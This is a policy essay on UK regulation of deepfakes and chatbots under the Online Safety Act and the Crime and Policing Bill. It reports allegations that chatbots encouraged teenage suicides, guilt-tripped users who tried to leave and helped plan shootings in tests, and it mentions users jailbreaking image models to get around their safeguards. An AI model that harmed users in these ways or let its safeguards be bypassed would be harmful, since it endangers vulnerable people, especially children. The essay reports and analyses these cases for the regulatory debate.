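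Deciding who judges what is false is harder. A court can establish whether an MP announced a defection, but it would struggle with an AI-made video of a minister saying openly what critics believed the government was planning in secret. The video's makers might argue that it was based in fact, even though the minister had never said the words. A narrow ban would cover only invented words and actions, leaving voters and journalists to argue over what a policy means. It would also not cover most disinformation, since a false caption on a real photograph can deceive people just as well.

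Any of these versions would be difficult to enforce. Lisa Forte, a cybersecurity specialist on the BCS panel, said that many of the most damaging fakes come from hostile states and other bad actors, who would ignore a request to watermark their work. Clement-Jones's answer was to regulate the companies whose tools they use. That would stop some people, but it might not stop a foreign state, which can run its own software.

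James Davenport, a computer scientist on the same panel, suggested marking genuine photographs instead, to show that nobody had altered them. This does not depend on the faker's cooperation, but Davenport pointed out that a genuine photograph may still be presented as showing somewhere else. Tom Bristow, a Politico journalist, thought the most effective step would be for the parties to agree not to use deepfakes and to expose any they found. Rival parties had apparently already declined to spread a fake recording of Starmer berating his staff.

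### Effects on votes and trust

There is much more evidence that people worry about political deepfakes than that deepfakes change election results. In the BCS survey, 65% of members were concerned that deepfakes would affect the outcome of the 2024 election. Clement-Jones disagreed because he expected the winning margin to be so large that "no deep fake will be able to influence the outcome". Labour won by a landslide, so that election is a poor test of how a deepfake could affect a close one.

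There was no clear case in other countries of a deepfake affecting an election result either. In Slovakia, a fake recording of a candidate saying he had rigged the election went viral, but Bristow said it was still unclear whether deepfakes affected results. By December 2024, Chadwick and Jennings (2024), in *Universities must lend their weight to combating AI disinformation*, were looking back on predictions of the "first deepfake elections". They thought that people had become less susceptible but that the threat remained.

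Deepfakes may damage trust more than they change votes. In a 2024 Ofcom survey cited by Full Fact, 56% of people were concerned about the effect of deepfakes on the general election, and 46% were unsure whether they had seen one. People who cannot tell whether a recording is fake may come to doubt genuine ones too. Forte was more worried that voters would give up and stay at home than that a fake would change their choice. The survey did not measure whether either of these effects occurred.

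Sexual deepfakes also threaten democracy. The Munich Security Conference warned that people who spread disinformation increasingly use such images to drive women out of politics. The intimate-image offences therefore protect elections in a way that the law on false statements does not, because they also cover women who never stand for office, while that law covers only lies about candidates.

The evidence from 2024 may also be out of date, because AI video has become more convincing since then. Henry Ajder, an expert on deepfakes, told PoliticsHome there was "no question" that people would use Google's Veo 3 video generator for political disinformation in the UK. He was most concerned about local contests, such as a council race in which a candidate or their team makes the fake. The large national margin reassured Clement-Jones in 2024, but a few dozen votes can decide a council race, and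 there may be no local reporter to check the video.

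## Chatbots and the case for regulating generative AI

Deepfakes mostly spread through social networks, which the Online Safety Act covers. Parliament built the Act around posts and search results, but a chatbot can harm someone in a private conversation. Children use chatbots more than adults do, and both groups turn to them for companionship, according to Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026).

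### Where the Act stops

The Act regulates types of service, so whether it covers an AI model depends on how a company offers that model. According to Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025), the Act does not cover a chatbot if people can interact only with the chatbot and not with other users, it does not search several websites or databases, and it cannot generate pornography.

| Example | Position under the Act | Why |
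|---|---|---|
| A homework assistant that searches the web | Inside, as a search service | It draws its answers from several websites |
| A chatbot on a social network, whose pictures users post | The posts are inside | AI content that one user shares with others counts like any other post |
| A companion bot that talks privately to one child | Outside, if it neither searches nor can generate pornography | There is no other user and no search |

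An app where users design characters for each other to talk to may be a user-to-user service under the Online Safety Act, because one user encounters what another has made. In Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a minister assured peers that a chatbot which searches the live internet counts as a search service. But such a chatbot does not search for every reply, and Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* (2026) notes that pictures and videos a chatbot makes without searching are generally outside the Act unless they are pornographic.

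In March 2026, Clement-Jones accused Ofcom of "tactical ambiguity" about stand-alone chatbots. This was a little harsh, since Ofcom had published its three conditions in December. However, the conditions do not settle what happens when a chatbot searches for some answers but not others.

### His argument

Clement-Jones made his case mainly in two speeches on the Crime and Policing Bill, on 2 and 18 March 2026. In the second speech, published by Parallel Parliament, he called the harm from chatbots "not incidental but engineered by design". He said that companies make chatbots that act as confidants or romantic partners, and that children become emotionally dependent on them. Some bots make users feel guilty for trying to end a conversation.

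He did not trust companies to give this up voluntarily, because it keeps people talking. He also thought it was not enough to punish them after a child had come to harm.

Existing law also has trouble with a machine that has no intentions. Many crimes depend on what the offender meant or knew. Under section 192 of the Act, a service judging whether content is illegal must consider this mental element, and for a bot's output it considers the state of mind of the person who controls the bot. That works for a fraudster with an automated account but works badly for a chatbot that composes its own replies, since nobody at the company meant to produce the particular sentence, and one company may have trained the model while another runs the app. "A bot does not intend harm, but it can be designed to cause it," Clement-Jones said. He concluded that the law should give suppliers duties that apply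 before release.

The argument about design is persuasive on emotional dependency, because a company chooses its chatbot's personality. It is weaker on self-harm. Clement-Jones said that chatbots' ability to give explicit self-harm information was "not a flaw but a design feature", but such advice brings a company lawsuits and bad publicity, so failed safeguards are a more likely explanation. Testing before release could reveal either problem, while a ban on manipulative design would address only emotional dependency.

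Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, argues that many chatbot bills copy ineffective social media rules, such as age verification and content restrictions. She prefers transparency, targeted safeguards and more help for parents. Some of the measures Clement-Jones supported are of the kind she prefers, including a requirement for chatbots to direct users to help when they ask about suicide.

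#### The Setzer and Raine cases

Clement-Jones cited the deaths of two American teenagers in his case for regulation. Sewell Setzer III died by suicide in 2024, aged 14, after months of conversations on Character.AI, a companion chatbot service. Adam Raine died by suicide in 2025, aged 16, after long conversations with ChatGPT. Both families sued, alleging that the companies had supplied defective products that encouraged their sons or failed to interrupt them.

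When Clement-Jones spoke in March 2026, no court had decided whether a chatbot caused either death. He told peers that both families were pursuing legal action, but Setzer's family had agreed in January to settle with Character.AI and Google, so there would be no verdict in their case. The Raines' case against OpenAI was continuing, and OpenAI denied responsibility. In April he told the Lords that a chatbot had "captured, coerced and encouraged" Setzer to kill himself, stating the family's allegation as fact.

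Neither death clearly illustrates the gap in British law. ChatGPT can search the web, so it is at least partly a search service in the UK, and Character.AI lets users share characters they have made. But a regulator could reasonably require companies to test how their chatbots respond to suicidal children, even without proof of what caused these deaths, because it is foreseeable that such children will confide in them. Sending someone to prison for supplying a chatbot needs a stronger justification.

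### AI-generated child abuse material

Making, possessing or distributing AI-generated child sexual abuse images was already a crime in the UK. The Crime and Policing Bill added an offence aimed at AI models adapted to produce such images. Clement-Jones supported the new offences in October 2025 (Parallel Parliament's *All 17 Lord Clement-Jones contributions to the Crime and Policing Bill 2024-26*).

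Baroness Kidron thought the tools offence left out the larger danger. She had drafted an earlier version and said the government had narrowed it to files created "deliberately and exclusively" for this purpose. General-purpose models can produce the same images if users "jailbreak" them, which means getting around their safeguards.

Kidron's Amendment 266, which Clement-Jones supported, would have required every online service, including generative AI models, to assess how likely people were to use it to make such images. The text is in Parallel Parliament's *All 9 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Crime and Policing Act 2026*. A company that found a risk would have had to agree with Ofcom on steps to reduce it, or with the National Crime Agency if the Online Safety Act did not cover the service. The maximum penalty would have been the same as under the Online Safety Act. Kidron gave the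 example of Stable Diffusion, an image model that anyone can download. Stanford researchers had found child abuse images in its training data.

The Home Office minister, Lord Hanson of Flint, said the duty would burden Ofcom and the National Crime Agency and duplicate the Online Safety Act. The government instead created a defence for authorised testers, who might otherwise commit a crime by checking whether a model would produce an illegal image. Kidron said this permitted testing but did not require it.

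She tried again on 2 March 2026 with Amendment 209, which Clement-Jones signed. It would have given companies 14 days to deal with a risk. In Westminster Brief's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026), he cited a 380% rise in confirmed cases of AI-generated child exploitation imagery. The figure came from the Internet Watch Foundation, which finds such material and works to remove it. He replied to Hanson that protecting children was not an unnecessary burden, and that peers could not rely on an Act written before generative AI to cover these models.

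Lord Davies of Gower, speaking for the Conservatives, asked what standard the assessments would have to meet and what would happen if a company did a superficial one. Kidron replied that Parliament normally creates a duty and leaves Ofcom and the government to write the guidance. The Online Safety Act's own risk assessments work this way, so his objection was not strong. Hanson had a better point about resources. The National Crime Agency faces tens of millions of referrals a year, and he wanted the police to spend their time protecting children and arresting offenders. But that was a reason to give Ofcom the whole job rather than leave the assessments voluntary.

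The case for checking before release is especially strong for models that people can download, because the developer cannot recall the copies if it discovers a problem later.

Kidron insisted on a vote but did not expect to win it, because the government had told its peers to oppose her and the Conservatives were not backing her. The final Act includes the tools offence. For AI services more generally, it "only lays the groundwork" for regulation, according to Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026).

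### New offences or a ministerial power

In February 2026 the prime minister, Keir Starmer, promised to "shut a legal loophole" and make all chatbot providers follow the Act's rules on illegal content, DW reported. The government sought to do this through Amendment 429B to the Crime and Policing Bill, a Henry VIII power, which lets ministers change an Act of Parliament by regulations instead of by a new Act.

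Kidron wanted to put the rules into the Bill itself. Clement-Jones co-signed her amendments, which the Lords debated on 18 March. One, printed by Parallel Parliament, would make it a crime to supply a chatbot that promoted terrorism, threatened national security or encouraged activity that endangered the public. It would also be an offence to supply a chatbot without assessing these risks, or to fail to act on a risk before release. The maximum sentence would be five years in prison.

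For users under 18, the amendments also covered pornography, bullying and content that encourages suicide, self-injury or eating disorders, according to RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026). Amendment 433 dealt with manipulative design, such as the guilt-tripping that Clement-Jones had described.

Kidron argued that the government's power covered only illegal content and gave parents no one to go to for help, since Ofcom has no duty to handle individual complaints and the police do not treat a chatbot as a suspect. She also cited tests by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, in which eight out of ten chatbots would help plan shootings in the United States.

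#### His four conditions

Clement-Jones said his party would vote for Kidron's amendments. If they failed, it would consider Amendment 429B only with four binding assurances. Without them he called it "a dangerous blank cheque". He wanted:

- **More scrutiny by Parliament.** Peers can normally only accept or reject regulations. For major decisions he wanted the equivalent of the "super-affirmative" procedure, in which ministers publish a draft and consider Parliament's comments before seeking approval.
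- **Technical information for Ofcom.** Companies would have to document how their systems work and share this with the regulator.
- **No need to prove human intent.** Regulations would remove this requirement for AI-generated content and define who controls a system at each stage of its supply.
- **No wider use of the power.** Ministers could not use it to change the law for services that do not involve AI.

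The dispute over Category 1 gave him reason for distrust, because Parliament had allowed ministers to regulate small, risky sites and they chose not to. The Conservatives also disliked the power. Davies called it "the Henry VIII power to end all Henry VIII powers" and warned that a future government could use it to remove all regulation of AI.

#### Who would go to prison?

Davies was unhappy with Kidron's proposed offences too. He asked whether the guilty person would be the engineer who developed the chatbot, the employee who pressed "publish", the managers, the investors or the chief executive. He also asked whether Apple would be liable for listing the app in its store.

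These questions were fair, because the text applied to anyone who created, supplied "or otherwise made available" such a chatbot, which could easily include an app store. The main offence also had no exception for a company that had tested its product carefully and still missed something. Kidron did not answer the questions directly but offered to improve the wording with both sides over the following weeks. The wording could have been improved, since the same Bill's offence for nudification tools has a defence for careful suppliers.

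The government argued that Ofcom could regulate chatbots under one consistent system. Hanson asked for "breathing space" to consult and reminded peers that they could reject the resulting regulations. Ofcom can also fine a company without deciding which employee was to blame. However, Lauro Fava of Pinsent Masons warned that chatbots would probably need tailored rules, adding complexity to an Act that was already too prescriptive.

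The plan also depends on how Ofcom uses its powers. The former Culture Secretary Jeremy Wright told the Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *The Online Safety Act* (2026) inquiry in November that the Act allowed more action than Ofcom was prepared to take. Ofcom had just found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content nine months after the children's duties took effect. Wright cautioned that this might be because the harms were multiplying rather than because the Act was failing.

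#### The outcome

The Lords approved Kidron's amendments on 18 March, but the government rejected them in the Commons and offered a power of its own and a progress report by December 2026 instead. When the Bill returned on 16 April, Clement-Jones told peers that the report would "protect absolutely no one today", in a speech published by Parallel Parliament. He complained that the government had dropped personal liability for senior managers and ignored designs that were harmful but legal. Kidron asked the Lords to insist on her amendments. She acknowledged that Hanson had offered to show his regulations to the House, its committees and her personally, which would informally provide some of the scrutiny Clement-Jones wanted.

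The government largely prevailed. The Bill became law on 29 April and inserted a new section 216A into the Online Safety Act. The section lets ministers amend that Act to reduce harm from illegal AI-generated content or from the use of AI services to commit priority offences. Its stated purpose partly meets Clement-Jones's fourth condition, but does not cover a companion bot that makes a child dependent without breaking any law.

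The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act, passed on the same day, may help with that. It lets ministers restrict children's access to online services or particular features. Ministers could use it to set a minimum age for companion chatbots or limit how long a child uses one, though this would not make the chatbot safer for those still allowed to use it.

### A general AI law

Clement-Jones sees chatbots as one example of a wider problem. He wants a law covering AI in every sector, with stricter duties for riskier systems and compulsory testing of high-risk models. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of companies developing the most powerful models. In January 2026 he complained that ministers had produced neither a consultation nor a draft Bill, and in June he called the promise "abandoned without explanation" (Parallel Parliament's *Digital Safety* (2026)).

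Baroness Lloyd of Effra replied in January that "the vast majority of AI should be regulated at the point of use" by existing expert regulators. The medicines regulator, for example, was already working on AI in medical devices. Regulating at the point of use makes sense where the danger depends on the setting, since a mistake that is harmless in a film recommendation could kill a hospital patient.

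It makes less sense for companion chatbots, which have no specialist regulator. A small company that builds an app on somebody else's model can add instructions and filters but may be unable to change how the model was trained. The setting hardly matters for child abuse images, because no ordinary use makes them acceptable. Lloyd's phrase "vast majority" allows for exceptions, and both are good candidates. It would be harder to decide which other general-purpose models count as high-risk, since their developers cannot foresee every use.

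Clement-Jones also argued that regulating use would fail completely for superintelligence, AI that surpasses humans in every field, because people might no longer be able to control it. He has joined an international call to prohibit its development until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. The case for testing chatbots does not depend on this much larger demand.

Two parliamentary committees have since moved closer to his position. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) concluded that developers have too much freedom to pass liability to the businesses that use their systems. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed gaps in the law, including on safety evidence before release and powers to stop dangerous systems.

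In October, ministers also proposed a clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let the government inspect AI companies based anywhere in the world and test their platforms, according to Smith (2026) in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*.

### What ministers have done with the new powers

Ministers have moved fastest on children's access to social media. On 9 June 2026 Clement-Jones asked them to base age limits on addictive features such as infinite scrolling instead of a blanket ban, but the government chose to ban under-16s from social media. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Fact sheet* (2026) promised the first regulations by the end of the year and changes in spring 2027. Stanciuc (2026) had reported in June that the restrictions would extend to chatbots, in *UK under-16s social media rules to reach into gaming and AI chatbots*.

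On 8 September the Culture Secretary, Lisa Nandy, promised a further law requiring major technology companies to build protections for children into their devices. The aim is to stop children taking, sharing or viewing nude images (Hansard, *Online Safety*, 2026). Nandy considered the changes offered by Apple and Google inadequate, but said the government would reconsider the need for a law if companies solved the problem first. The protections might stop a child from opening or forwarding an AI-generated nude, but they would not stop an adult from making one on another device. Nandy did not mention chatbots in her statement.

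Meanwhile, Ofcom has continued to use its existing powers. In November it proposed tougher rules requiring platforms to tackle child abuse material, including AI-generated images, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Strikes Back Against AI Child Abuse With Tough New Rules* (2026). Those rules would not cover companion bots that fall outside the Act. To regulate these bots, ministers would have to use section 216A. The progress report they offered peers in April is due by the end of the year.
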